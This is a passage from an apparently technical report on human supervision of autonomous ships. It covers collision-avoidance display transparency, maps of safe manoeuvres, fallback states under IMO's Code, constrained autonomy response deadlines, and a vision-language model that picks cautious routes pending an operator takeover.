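Raw data, such as camera video, show the sea around the ship but not how the software has interpreted it. An operator who spots a fishing boat on the video can't tell from the video whether the software has detected it.

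Transparency is a property of the display, separate from the operator's trust in the system. A good display will sometimes lower that trust by revealing that the software is wrong. A designer who measures success by how much operators trust the system may therefore produce a display that is reassuring instead of informative.

### One encounter, layer by layer

*Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) analyses the mental work of avoiding a collision to decide what a collision-avoidance system should show. It sorts the information this work requires into four layers, which follow a standard model of information processing and are much the same as the four parts of IMO's control action. In a presentation, van de Merwe (2023) labels the layers detected objects, risk picture, planned actions and action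 execution.

Suppose an autonomous ship is heading north at 12 knots. A coaster, a small cargo ship, is two nautical miles ahead and two to the right, heading west at the same speed. If neither ship changes course or speed, they will collide in ten minutes. The collision regulations require the autonomous ship to give way because the coaster is on its starboard side. The software plans a 30-degree turn to starboard, which would take the ship behind the coaster, with a closest distance of 0.73 nautical miles between them.

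A small fibreglass fishing boat is also stopped 1.5 miles away in the direction of the planned turn. It has no transponder and gives a weak radar echo, and the software has missed it. The ship would have passed the boat at three-quarters of a mile on the old course, but on the new one it will reach the boat in seven and a half minutes.

| Layer | What the display shows | What the operator can check | Error that could stay hidden without it |
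|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | One vessel, the coaster | Whether every vessel on the camera and radar has a marker | The software has missed the fishing boat |
| Risk picture | Collision with the coaster in ten minutes; own ship gives way | Whether the software has ranked the dangers correctly and applied the right rule | The software has found the fishing boat but classed it as a buoy |
| Planned actions | Turn 30° to starboard, pass 0.73 miles behind the coaster | Whether the new track is clear and leaves enough room | The route avoids the coaster but leads to the fishing boat |
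| Action execution | Ordered and actual heading, rudder angle and speed | Whether the ship is carrying out the plan | The rudder has not moved |

The software's confidence matters to every layer of this scheme rather than forming a layer of its own. Its confidence might be 98% that the coaster is a ship, lower that the coaster will hold its course, and high that the rudder is working. A single overall figure would not show which of these is in doubt.

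Even separate figures would not reveal the fishing boat, because the software has no estimate for an object it hasn't detected. But it could show where its sensors are weak. For example, it could shade the area of the chart where waves are cluttering the radar and small boats might go unnoticed, so the operator would know where to point a camera.

The risk picture, the plan and the confidence figures all depend on the list of detected objects. If a boat is missing from that list, they will be consistent with one another but wrong. The operator can discover the error only by comparing the list with something that doesn't depend on it, such as the camera image. Marking the listed objects on that image would make the comparison easy, since a boat without a marker would stand out.

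Video alone would be less safe than it seems, because an operator who saw a fishing boat on the video might assume the ship was about to avoid it.

### A sense of being on board

Gusev, Tufte and colleagues at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) have concentrated on presenting the vessel's surroundings to the operator rather than the software's reasoning. They built Prometheus, a workstation for operating vessels from shore. Over seven design cycles, it developed from a single screen in a van to a cockpit with a 225-degree panoramic display, according to *Situation awareness by design*, an account by the Norwegian industry network Ocean Autonomy Cluster. The operator hears each sound from its actual direction and feels feedback through the controls.

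The group used operators' comments, structured usability tests and biometric measurements, and tried the workstation on the small ferry milliAmpere1. According to Ocean Autonomy Cluster, the panorama, sound and controls substantially improved operators' situational awareness and reduced their mental load. The account omits the number of operators and the size of the improvements, so it is better evidence that the design works on a real vessel than of how much it helps.

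Prometheus is mainly a workstation for remote control, in which the operator steers. A supervisor would instead benefit from the panorama as an independent view to check the software against. But its quality depends on the video, and a ship that relies on Starlink may not have the upload speed for a sharp panorama when the operator wants one.

Some displays that give a sense of the surroundings don't offer that check. *Maritime head-up display (mHUD)* describes a two-metre ring of LEDs for ships' bridges and operations centres that shows land, buoys and traffic in poor visibility. Twelve navigation students tried it in a bridge simulator. The ring should need far less data than video, but it can light up only for objects that a sensor or chart has supplied, so it would not show the missed fishing boat.

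### Experiments with navigators

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment on the layers, in which 34 navigators interpreted what an autonomous collision and grounding avoidance system was showing them. According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected situational awareness and task performance, but not mental workload.

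This is consistent with an earlier review for the same dissertation, in which van de Merwe and colleagues examined 17 articles on transparency in various fields. They found that transparency had a promising effect on performance, without adding workload, when people supervised a system or responded to its proposals.

The result is encouraging because gaining situational awareness is probably one of the slowest steps in a takeover. But the navigators only had to interpret a display, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether they would have taken control sooner or chosen a better manoeuvre. With 34 participants, it could detect a large increase in workload but could easily miss a modest one.

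Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) obtained a more mixed result in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*. They designed layers of labels, diagrams and simulations and tested them on nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator. To measure awareness, they interrupted the exercise and asked participants about the current situation. Participants preferred the layers that helped them project what would happen next. But the layers did not improve awareness uniformly across perception, understanding and projection, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

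An operator who does not intervene may be doing the job well or badly. In the encounter with the coaster, the operator is right to leave a sensible plan alone, and Madsen (2024), in *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, lists refraining from intervention "when necessary" among the points that matter. But an operator who leaves the same plan alone while the ship heads for the fishing boat has been made complacent by a clear picture. To distinguish good judgment from complacency, an experiment has to include cases in which the software is wrong and count how often participants catch the error.

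Evidence from outside shipping is another reason for caution. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) tested transparency in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator and found benefits when the automation controlled individual components, but did not reproduce them for automation that acted more like an independent agent. A ship's navigation system, which assesses traffic and chooses its own manoeuvres, is more like the second case.

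### Why this manoeuvre and not another

Operators may want to know more than what the ship is going to do. Jose and colleagues argue that people usually ask for an explanation by comparison: why turn to starboard instead of slowing down? They built a system that answers such questions for a common type of collision-avoidance software, which gives every possible route a cost and picks the cheapest. The total cost is a sum of separate parts:

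total cost = collision risk + breaches of the collision regulations + deviation from the planned course and speed + abrupt changes

To explain its choice of route, the system compares that route with an alternative. It finds the criterion on which the chosen route has the greatest advantage, then describes that advantage in a sentence using a measure a navigator would recognise, such as the distance at which two ships will pass.

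The invented costs below show how this would work in the encounter with the coaster.

| Part of the cost | Turn 30° to starboard (chosen) | Keep course and speed |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 5 | 80 |
| Breaches of the regulations | 0 | 20 |
| Deviation from the plan | 15 | 0 |
| **Total** | **20** | **100** |

The greatest advantage is in collision risk, where the difference is 75. The display would therefore show that the turn takes the ship 0.73 miles from the coaster, while keeping the present course leads to a collision.

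Because the explanation comes directly from the costs, it gives the real reason for the choice rather than a plausible story made up afterwards. However, the method includes only the parts of the cost on which the chosen route does better, so the explanation omits that route's disadvantages, in this case 15 points for leaving the planned course. The omission hardly matters here, but an operator choosing between two closely matched routes would want to see both sides.

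The explanation would not reveal the fishing boat either. The software calculates zero risk of hitting it on every route, so the sentence about the coaster would be true but would not help the operator.

Jose and colleagues tried the explanations on four experienced deck officers. Each watched videos of four encounters, two with a single vessel and two with several, and decided whether to accept the proposed manoeuvre or take over. They could pause and rewind the videos. The officers found the explanations useful for understanding the system and liked having another manoeuvre to compare. They were less sure that they had enough information to decide, perhaps partly because the display lacked the charts, radar plots and camera views they normally use.

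The officers accepted 12 of the software's 16 proposals. Three of the four refusals came in one encounter, in which two vessels were approaching head-on. The officers wanted to call the other vessels and agree on a manoeuvre that would have broken one of the collision regulations. The software could not offer this solution because it had no way to contact other vessels. Unclear explanations were not the reason for these refusals.

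With four participants, the study can suggest improvements to the display but cannot show how much it helps. Jose and colleagues warn that people tend to like a new tool because it is new. The simulated software also had every vessel's exact position, so the officers never had to spot a detection error.

### A map of safe courses and speeds

An operator who rejects the software's only proposal has to find another manoeuvre, often from scratch and with little time left. *A ship collision avoidance system for human-machine cooperation during collision avoidance* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by giving the operator a map of the possible manoeuvres. The paper distinguishes five things that software can show, each giving the operator different options.

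| The software shows | The operator can |
|---|---|
| One safe manoeuvre | Accept it or steer manually |
| The best manoeuvre by a set criterion | Also change the criterion |
| Several safe manoeuvres | Pick one of them |
| A whole region of safe manoeuvres | Choose freely within the region |
| All the dangerous regions | Also test a manoeuvre of their own |

Each point on the map stands for one manoeuvre, such as a combination of course and speed. The software colours the points that would lead to a collision, and the operator picks one of the others. Of the methods Huang and colleagues compare, only the velocity obstacle method fully supports all five kinds of display.

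In its simplest form, the method calculates how close the ship would come to another vessel if both held their course and speed:

closest distance = |p × u| ÷ |u|

Here p is the other vessel's position relative to the ship, and u is the ship's velocity minus the other vessel's. If the two vessels are closing and the result is below the safety margin, that combination of course and speed is dangerous. Repeating the calculation for each vessel gives dangerous areas that overlap on the map.

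To pass the coaster with a margin of half a mile at 12 knots, the ship must avoid all courses within about 20 degrees of north. The planned 30-degree turn lies just outside this range, so the map would show it as safe. If the software had detected the fishing boat, the dangerous range would extend to about 50 degrees on the starboard side. The operator would see at once that a 30-degree turn was unsafe, but a 60-degree turn, or slowing to 6 knots on the present course, would clear both vessels.

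The map is therefore most useful after the operator has decided to intervene. It would also have helped the three of the four officers in Jose and colleagues' study who wanted to choose the alternative themselves. Madsen and Kim (2024) similarly argue in *A state-of-the-art review of AI decision transparency for autonomous shipping* that alternative decisions should be easy to carry out as well as visible.

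But any mistake in the list of detected objects carries over to the map, and with the boat missing, the map would show a course towards it as safe. A ship also can't change course or speed instantly, so a point that looks safe may be out of reach. Huang and colleagues adapted their system to the limits on how a ship can move, and showed in simulations that it could avoid collisions and share decisions with an operator. A trial with navigators would be needed to find out how fast an officer under pressure can read such a map.

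### Does more information slow the operator down?

All these displays take time to read. In the head-on encounter discussed earlier, an operator whose ship had to finish its turn by half a mile had 11 seconds to notice, understand and decide. An explanation that takes ten seconds to read would use nearly all of that time, so it would be worth reading only if it saved the operator more than ten seconds of working things out.

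The officers' answers in Jose and colleagues' study suggested that on-screen explanations added to their workload. One officer barely looked at them in the first encounter because the planned track already made the manoeuvre clear. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Both could easily be right, since an explanation only adds reading when a turn is obvious but may save a good deal of thinking when it is confusing.

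Research on military systems mostly suggests that transparency does not slow operators down. DST Group, an Australian defence research organisation, reviewed five studies in which transparency did not seem to affect response time or workload. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* describes one such experiment, in which people managing a team of uncrewed vehicles performed better with more transparency and took no longer. Earlier research had found that transparency improved performance but increased workload and slowed responses.

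Adding information about uncertainty to a display may make it less useful. Only one of the five studies in DST Group's review measured situational awareness. It found an improvement when the display showed the software's reasoning and predicted outcomes, but not when it also showed how uncertain these were. One study is weak evidence for leaving uncertainty out, especially as operators need some warning that the software may be mistaken. But it suggests designers should test each addition separately, because two useful pieces of information can be less useful together.

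Comparing workload only on ordinary encounters may also underestimate the benefit of transparency. *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems* describes how workload jumps when something unexpected happens and the operator can't make sense of the automation's behaviour. A display that takes a little extra effort all day could be worthwhile if it helps the operator at that moment.

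### Displays that change by themselves

One way to limit how much the operator must read is to show details only when they are useful. The simplest version lets the operator ask for an explanation when a manoeuvre looks odd. Jose and colleagues favour exploring this, though the officers in their study disagreed about when explanations should appear. The weakness of relying on requests is that an operator who has noticed nothing odd won't make one.

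The *Review of Explainable Decision Support* proposes a more ambitious framework, in which the system estimates the operator's state and adjusts what the display explains and when. The measurements it considers include brain activity, recorded with electrodes or with light shone through the scalp. The display would show less when the operator is overloaded and more when they need to prepare to take control.

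This could confuse the operator in a new way. Suppose the software has detected the fishing boat this time. The boat is three-quarters of a mile clear of the ship's present track, so the display ranks it as unimportant. The coaster then becomes a problem, and the system estimates that the operator is overloaded and removes unimportant objects from the screen. The operator takes control and turns 30 degrees to starboard, towards a boat that was on the screen a minute earlier. The ranking was correct for the course the software planned to follow, but it didn't account for the operator's turn.

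Missing information also becomes ambiguous. If a warning about poor radar conditions disappears, the radar may have recovered, or the system may have hidden the warning to reduce the operator's workload. The confusion on the Manawanui's bridge was similar, but it concerned the steering mode rather than the display mode. The ambiguity gets worse at a change of watch or when a colleague comes to help, because the two people's screens could be filtering information about the same ship differently.

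The estimate of the operator's state may also be wrong. An operator sitting still with a steady pulse may be in full control of the situation or unaware that anything is happening, and these two states require opposite displays.

Display changes are easier to accept when the operator can see what has changed and why. In the system that SINTEF and Kongsberg Maritime are developing, the screens switch to a full overview of a ship when it gets into difficulty. This change is clear because it comes with an alert and adds information instead of removing it. A cautious designer could follow that pattern by keeping the vessels, the planned track and the control status in fixed places at all times, and letting only the explanations appear and disappear. A button to freeze the display would also help.

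Jose and colleagues leave on-demand explanations to future work, and the review's framework is a proposal. Neither gives evidence that an adaptive display would shorten a takeover. A useful trial would compare adaptive, fixed and on-demand displays, and test whether operators knew what information the screen was currently hiding. If they didn't, they would have misunderstood the display, even if it saved them reading time.

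### What the Code asks for and how to test it

IMO's Code calls for systems to be transparent about their operations and decision-making, and for software to be "transparent and explainable" throughout its operational life and for all decisions. A navigation system should be able to make the information it has obtained, and all its analysis, accessible "as necessary". Operators should receive accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information in a form they can understand, and should know when conditions deviate from the operational envelope.

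Much of the provision on explainability concerns documents. It calls for auditable methods, data sources and design procedures, so that the relevant personnel understand the technology and how it was developed. This is useful to an inspector with a week to review a file, but does little to help an operator who has 75 seconds and needs to know how the software is interpreting the coaster.

The Code's provision on verification comes closest to what an operator needs. Under it, operators should be able to verify the system's behaviour at any time, including the accuracy of its output. Read strictly, this means they must have something to compare the output with, such as camera or radar images, because they can't check a list of detected vessels against itself. But the Code names "timely indicators of task status" as the means of verification. A green light labelled "collision avoidance active"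 would fit that description, yet it would stay green even if the ship were heading for a fishing boat that the system had not detected.

The Code does not specify which layers the operator should see, whether sensor images must accompany them, how the software should express its confidence, or whether a display may change by itself. Leaving the design open is reasonable while researchers are still comparing displays. The lack of a defined test of operators' understanding is a bigger gap. The Code's list of what a plan for verifying an autonomous ship should consider includes faults, unexpected inputs, fallback states and cybersecurity, but not whether operators can understand the system. The closest provision involves remote operators in validating the system in real-case scenarios to ensure "practical usability and operational soundness", but it doesn't specify what they should be able to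 understand or how to measure whether they do.

A shipowner could test transparency by having operators watch realistic encounters on the actual display, some with correct software and others with an error planted in one layer: a missing boat, a misjudged risk, a route into danger or a rudder that doesn't respond. The test would record how many errors the operators caught and how long they took. It would also record how often they intervened when nothing was wrong, because an operator who rejected every manoeuvre would catch every error.

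Such a test would be demanding but feasible. To show with 95% confidence that operators catch at least 90% of the errors in a layer, they would have to catch 29 in a row, assuming the cases are independent. Four layers would take 116 planted errors, plus the correct encounters mixed in. Several operators could share these encounters. The operators would probably be more alert than on an ordinary watch, because they would know that some encounters contained errors, so a display that still failed the test would not be ready for service.

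## How the ship stays safe until a human responds

Even with a good display, an operator needs seconds or minutes to take control, and occasionally nobody responds. Until someone does, safety depends on the ship's functional stability, meaning that its software must keep working or at least degrade predictably and safely.

Functional stability largely determines how much time the operator has. If a ship in a channel loses its satellite position and the software can no longer steer, the ship may leave the channel within 30 seconds. If the software can work out the position from radar, heading and speed for another ten minutes, the operator has 20 times as long to respond, which would be hard to match by using training or better screens to make the operator faster.

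The time the software can keep the ship safe on its own should be predictable as well as long. If it is sometimes ten minutes and sometimes 30 seconds, and the operator can't tell which to expect, they have to plan for 30 seconds.

Unstable software also makes the operator's job harder. If each ship needs help once an hour instead of once every ten hours, an operator with three ships gets about three calls an hour instead of one every three hours, and more of those calls will overlap.

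A poor intervention can disturb software that was working. For example, software might be holding a ship on track at 8 knots in a strong crosswind when an operator, worried about a ferry ahead, slows the ship to 3 knots and then hands control back. At that speed the rudder may be too weak for the software to hold the ship on track against the wind. This is one way bad interaction could make the software less stable, as Xiang and colleagues claim.

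### From normal operation to a contingency plan

IMO's Code separates the limits of a single system from those of the whole ship. A system's operational design domain is the range in which it can operate as intended. It covers outside conditions, such as wind and wave height, and internal events, such as a failed component. The operational envelope covers the whole ship and includes the design domains of all its relevant systems. One example of a limit in the Code is a maximum number of other ships within six nautical miles.

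When something goes wrong, the ship can pass through up to four stages:

- **Normal operation:** the ship is within its operational envelope.
- **Degraded state:** one system has left its design domain, but the ship as a whole can continue within its envelope.
- **Fallback state:** the ship can't stay within its envelope, so it enters a predefined state. The plan for this should cover how the ship enters the state, stays in it safely and eventually recovers.
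- **Contingency plan:** the ship has deviated even beyond its fallback state, and emergency procedures begin.

The Code also defines an unsafe state, which includes cases where a fault or failure has taken the ship outside its envelope and the ship has not reached a fallback state. If nobody corrects this, it could directly cause an accident.

The envelope should account for all reasonably foreseeable degraded states, so the owner has to decide in advance which failures the ship can keep sailing with. The Code is slightly inconsistent about what counts as a degraded state, because its chapter on system design describes a fallback state as operating "at a reduced performance level", which sounds more like a degraded state. Two designers could therefore classify the same camera failure differently, even though a fallback state has to meet stricter conditions.

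A fallback state should not create an intolerable risk, and the procedure for entering and leaving it should be testable. If the risk assessment requires it, the ship should have more than one independent fallback state available at any time. The ship's power supply and machinery should keep working in a fallback state, even without a connection to shore.

### A camera lost in fog, then a lost link

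For example, the operational envelope of an uncrewed coastal cargo ship might allow it to sail without working cameras if an operator is watching the radar picture, or without a link to the operator if the cameras work, but not if both the cameras and the link have failed.

| Event | Stage | What the ship does | What people ashore can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, everything works | Normal operation | Sails at 12 knots | Monitor the ship |
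| Fog blinds the cameras | Degraded state | Slows to 6 knots, navigates by radar and alerts the operator | Watch the radar and take control if necessary |
| The link fails | Fallback state | Goes to a waiting area and holds position with its thrusters | Try a backup link and warn other traffic |
| A thruster fails and the ship drifts | Contingency plan | Broadcasts a warning and drops anchor | Send a tug and call the coastguard |

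It took both the fog and the lost link to force this ship into a fallback state. An assessment that considered one failure at a time would miss this. Under the Code, the measures against risk should therefore also account for foreseeable events that affect several systems at once.

The order of the failures also affects what the operator knows. Here the operator learns about the fog before the link fails. If the link failed first, the ship would end up in the same fallback state, but nobody ashore would receive its report that the cameras were blind.

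Under the Code, the ship should be able to notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state, but the notice won't reach them if the communication link has failed. They then have to infer what the ship is doing, which they can do only if it follows a plan they already have, such as the list of fallback states, entry conditions and responses in the record attached to its safety certificate.

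If the ship is still in fog when the link returns, it should go back to the degraded state, at 6 knots with an operator watching, rather than straight back to 12 knots.

### No fallback is safe everywhere

A car with a problem can usually stop. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a paper on road vehicles, cites the car industry's definition of a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition". According to the paper, stopping doesn't count as safe, even for cars, if the remaining risk exceeds the accepted threshold.

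A ship with its engine stopped still drifts with the wind and current. In a 2-knot current it drifts about 62 metres a minute, so it would reach a shoal 500 metres away in about eight minutes. In *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021) use a ship at sea with a stopped engine as an example of why a fully safe condition may be impossible to define.

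The main alternatives each suit some situations and are dangerous in others:

| Fallback | Where it helps | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Near a hazard, because the ship takes longer to reach it | In a narrow channel with a crosswind, where the ship may lose steering |
| Hold position | In open water, with working thrusters | In front of a large ship that can't stop or pass |
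| Anchor | In shallow water away from traffic, because it needs little power | Over a cable or pipeline, or in a shipping lane |
| Continue on course | On the open sea, during a short loss of the link | Towards a bend, a shoal or a vessel that the software has missed |

A busy channel can rule out most of the ship's fallback options at once. Suppose the ship is travelling at 12 knots, with a loaded tanker one nautical mile behind at the same speed and a bend half a nautical mile ahead. If the ship stops, the tanker will reach it in little more than five minutes and may not be able to stop in that distance. If the ship anchors, it may swing across the channel. If it holds its course, it will run aground at the bend in two and a half minutes.

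The best option may be to follow the channel to a waiting area a mile ahead, which takes five minutes at 12 knots. Slowing to 6 knots because of the fog would double this to ten minutes, and the tanker would catch up by then unless it slowed as well. The ship would therefore have to warn the tanker by radio as well as steer. This fallback keeps the ship moving, so it requires the steering, radar and position system to be still working.

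A ship needs different fallback states for different parts of its route. Under the Code, owners should define the conditions for entering a fallback state in each phase of a voyage. If several fallback states are available, the ship's record should state the order in which the ship tries them.

### Constrained autonomy

A ship may not need a fallback if it calls an operator early enough. Rødseth and colleagues at SINTEF have developed this idea as constrained autonomy, in which the system works alone only within limits that leave enough time to call an operator.

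Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, use an ordinary autopilot to show that the same automatic steering can need different amounts of human attention. On an empty sea, the autopilot can sail the ship safely by itself for as long as the operator knows that nothing is in the way. Among other vessels, someone has to watch continuously, unless the ship also has an anti-collision radar that warns the operator early enough. The operator can then do something else until the warning comes.

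The theory compares two times. Rødseth and colleagues define the maximum response time, T<sub>MR</sub>, as the longest an operator will need to reach the controls, gain situational awareness and be ready to act. The response deadline, T<sub>DL</sub>, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep operating safely in the same situation. The ship can safely operate without constant attention only if:

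T<sub>DL</sub> > T<sub>MR</sub>

This is much the same as the earlier condition that the time available must cover the time needed, but here the software has to check it continuously during the voyage. Rødseth and Wennersberg use it to distinguish three modes:

| Mode | What the software can do | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator exclusive | At most assist | Stay in control, ready to intervene immediately |
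| Operator assisted | Control the ship, but not predict for how long | Pay continuous attention, apart from short absences at their own judgement |
| Constrained autonomous | Control the ship and give enough warning before it needs help | Respond to alerts within the maximum response time |

The software's design domain is larger than the area in which it can operate without the operator's constant attention. If the software waited until the edge of its design domain to call the operator, it would need a response immediately. The gap between the two limits gives the operator time to respond.

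The software also keeps control of the ship while it waits for a human to respond to a call for help. In an example by Rødseth and colleagues, the software requests an intervention because of dense traffic. If no one responds before the deadline, the ship enters a fallback state, which could mean stopping and holding position until the operator takes control.

How far ahead the ship must detect danger depends on who will respond. Rødseth and Wennersberg give 20 minutes as an example response time for a crew asleep on board during an ocean passage with nobody on watch ashore. If another ship approaches head-on and both travel at 12 knots, the software would have to recognise the danger at least eight nautical miles away. They think this may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar.

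They think an operator ashore will very likely respond in less than a minute. They base this partly on experiments in which seven seconds seemed to be enough for car drivers, and they assume that each operator has up to six ships, with colleagues to take over complex cases. Less than a minute seems optimistic for an operator already busy with another ship. Fjørtoft and Rødseth, in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, allow up to two minutes for an operator ashore who has to leave other tasks. They allow only ten minutes for someone who may be asleep, compared with twenty in the other example. They call their times indicative, and an approval would need measured ones.

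### Calculating the deadline

Each of a ship's functions may have a different deadline. Rødseth and colleagues take the shortest as the deadline for the whole ship. If the navigation software can continue safely for five minutes, the engine cooling for 12 and the power supply for 40, the operator has five minutes to respond.

Fjørtoft and Rødseth show how to derive a function's deadline from the steps that lead to a fallback. In their example, a ship following a planned track moves between three states depending on the visibility and on how closely and how soon another vessel will pass. For instance, the ship starts to avoid a collision when the predicted passing distance falls below one nautical mile. If it leaves the last state, it makes a full stop.

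The designer estimates the shortest time that each step could take, adds up the times along every possible path to the fallback, and uses the smallest total:

T<sub>DL</sub> = the smallest total time over all paths to a fallback

Suppose, with invented times, that traffic builds up gradually and the three steps to the full stop take 120, 60 and 30 seconds, or 210 seconds in total. In sudden fog, the ship might skip a state and reach the full stop in 60 + 30 = 90 seconds. The operator's deadline is then 90 seconds, even if fog is rare. An operator who needs 60 seconds to respond can safely do other work, but one who needs 120 seconds can't. The owner would have to keep that operator at the controls, improve the ship's sensors, or avoid waters where fog forms so quickly.

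The deadline cannot be calculated if the software might not be able to solve a problem. When a ship is surrounded by fishing boats, its route planner might find a way through in two seconds or never find one, so nobody can say in advance how long that step will take. Fjørtoft and Rødseth suggest that the designer either set a time limit, after which the software calls the operator, or require an operator to supervise such situations from the start. Either solution makes the deadline calculable, but some of the calls and supervision will turn out to be unnecessary.

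### Recognising a limit in time

Constrained autonomy depends on the software detecting that it is approaching a limit, which is much harder than detecting that it has crossed one. Under the Code, a system should be able to detect whether its current state meets its design domain, but by the time it detects a mismatch, the operator may already be too late to intervene.

For a condition that changes gradually, the software can raise the alert before the limit. For visibility, the calculation would be:

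visibility at the alert = lowest permitted visibility + fastest expected fall × response time

If the ship needs at least one nautical mile of visibility, and fog can reduce visibility by half a mile a minute, an operator who needs two minutes to respond should get the alert when visibility drops to two miles. An operator who needs ten minutes should get it at six miles. The slower operator would receive many more alerts on hazy days when no fog follows, and might start to ignore them. If fog forms faster than expected, either alert will come too late.

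Other vessels are harder to predict than fog because, as Rødseth and colleagues note, it is generally impossible to know what a person steering another ship will do in a complex situation. Software that assumes every vessel will hold its course may calculate a deadline of ten minutes, but nearly all of that time could disappear if one of them turns. If the software assumes that any vessel might turn at any moment, the deadline in a busy strait could be almost zero, and the ship would need an operator's constant attention.

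The most serious problem is a hazard that the software doesn't recognise. Constrained autonomy makes the operator's task clearer, but it can't ensure that the software detects every hazard. In the earlier encounter with the coaster, the ship was seven and a half minutes from a fishing boat that its sensors had missed. The software might have calculated a deadline of 20 minutes, because the calculation included only the objects it had detected.

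### Letting a vision-language model choose a cautious manoeuvre

Christensen and colleagues built Semantic Lookout for hazards that need interpretation, such as a diver's flag. The system is meant to keep the vessel safe between the alert and the operator's takeover.

When an alert arrives, the system takes one image from the forward camera. Software identifies the water and draws up to 15 short, straight, numbered routes that keep clear of the shore and other obstacles. A vision-language model then picks a route, or picks zero to hold position. The vessel follows the route at 1 knot until the operator takes over with a joystick, which they can do at any time. If the model gives no answer or an invalid one, the vessel holds position.

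Limiting the model to these routes prevents it from generating a course across a quay. It also leaves the voyage plan unchanged, which matters because the Code requires the master to approve any change to the plan.

Christensen and colleagues tested the choices on 40 harbour scenes. Ten showed a diver's flag, ten a person in the water, ten a fire and ten a warning sign. They used AI to add the fires and signs to real images. At least 11 people judged the routes in each scene, and a route counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them accepted it. For the models, the table shows the majority choice from three attempts.

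| Method | Acceptable choice | Among the people's best choices | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 68% | 48% | 16 seconds |
| Faster model | 60% | 40% | 7 seconds |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | None |
| Always take the route furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% | None |

The best model did better than the simple rules, but nearly a third of its choices were unacceptable. Because the test used only 40 scenes, the model's true rate of acceptable choices could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 80%, which overlaps with the ranges for both simple rules. Models were better at describing a scene than at choosing a route through it. They also had much more trouble with small objects than with obvious ones. About 1% of answers about fires were in the lowest-scoring quarter of all answers, compared with 64% of answers about diver's flags.

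In a simulation of the ten fire scenes, the best model's choices took the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire after one minute, while keeping the original course took it 4.3 metres closer. The result is encouraging, but a few metres would make little difference for a large cargo ship.

The team also made five runs on the water with a small research ferry and a diver's flag. Each time, the model chose a manoeuvre, the vessel began to carry it out, and an operator ashore took control and brought it to the dock. The runs show that the whole sequence can work on a real vessel. A person raised the alert by hand, though, so the runs didn't test whether the system can detect a hazard in time. A small separate test covered automatic alerts.

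The model used on the water took about 30 seconds to respond, which is 40% of the 75 seconds available in the head-on encounter. An operator already at the controls might take over before it responded. The method also assumes that the vessel starts from rest. A ship at 12 knots would travel about 185 metres in that time, so some of the routes in the image might be behind it.

The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well be faster and better at spotting a diver's flag, but they would still be limited by a single forward camera. Christensen and colleagues did not test the system at night or in bad visibility, and it reached the models over the internet. In the earlier example, fog would block the camera's view and the lost link would cut the ship off from the model. The ship would then hold position, which is the wrong choice in front of a tanker. Christensen and colleagues suggest adding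 radar and other sensors, and running smaller models on board.

### Checking the ship's deviations from shore

A ship can also react to a hazard that isn't there. If its software mistakes a heavy shower for a vessel, the ship may turn away from it and towards a real shoal. The University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)* describes a project on how operators ashore could detect and diagnose such deviations in time to act. According to *Assuring autonomous ships can operate as safely as manned ships*, from the Swedish university KTH, KTH did the research with Carmenta, Undheim Systems and Vindö Marin, and the Assuring Autonomy International Programme funded it.

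The researchers defined a design domain for shore-based monitoring of ships near the coast, then validated it in simulations and real conditions. They also ran shadow trials with maritime practitioners. They wanted operators to use their wider view of the area to check the ship's reasons for leaving its route. For example, if the ship mistakes a rain shower for another vessel, an operator can recognise the shower from weather radar information that the ship's software lacks.

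The University of York reports that the project showed operators can do this in time, but it gives no detection rates or response times. The task is difficult because a sensible evasive turn and a mistaken one may look the same at first.

The project called for more work on how operators could help the software reason without taking full control. If the operator could mark the shower as harmless, the software could correct its own route. This would be quicker than a full takeover and would avoid handing back a ship in a condition the software can't manage. The project also called for work on how to use reports from untrusted sources, such as members of the public, who may spot a drifting boat before any sensor does but may also be wrong.

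The project also warned that operators could take the blame for accidents they could not meaningfully influence. An operator who gets an alert 15 seconds before a collision is formally able to intervene but can probably do nothing useful. Under the Code, a ship's logs should contain enough detail to reconstruct its operations and automated decisions. If they also recorded the response deadline at each alert, investigators could see whether the operator had enough time to respond.

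## Whether a human on standby is a sufficient safeguard

The case for supervised autonomy rests on four premises:

1. Automation has limits.
2. A human can handle the cases beyond those limits.
3. The ship will call the human in time.
4. The human will have the information and authority to act.

If all four premises hold, supervision keeps the ship safe. They don't have to hold every time, because the standard in IMO's Code is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, and conventional ships also have accidents. But a single failed premise can cause an accident.

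### Testing the premises

The Code requires people to be ready to take over because automation has limits, which hardly anyone disputes. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a legal analysis based on a late draft, Friedman (2026) sees a contradiction between an autonomous ship working without human intervention and the Code requiring human oversight, which makes it questionable whether any function can be completely autonomous in practice. The adopted definition removes most of this difficulty because it covers systems that determine their own control actions "under specified conditions", so a function can be autonomous within those conditions and still need a human outside them.

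Whether a human can handle the remaining cases is less certain. Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* gives the example of the airliner that landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after a bird strike disabled both engines. The pilots had only minutes to assess the situation. The article attributes their success to decades of work on cockpit design and simulator training as well as to their skill. The landing shows that well-prepared people can cope with a rare emergency. But the pilots were already in the cockpit, while a remote operator may have been watching another ship and, as Bainbridge argued, may be out of practice.

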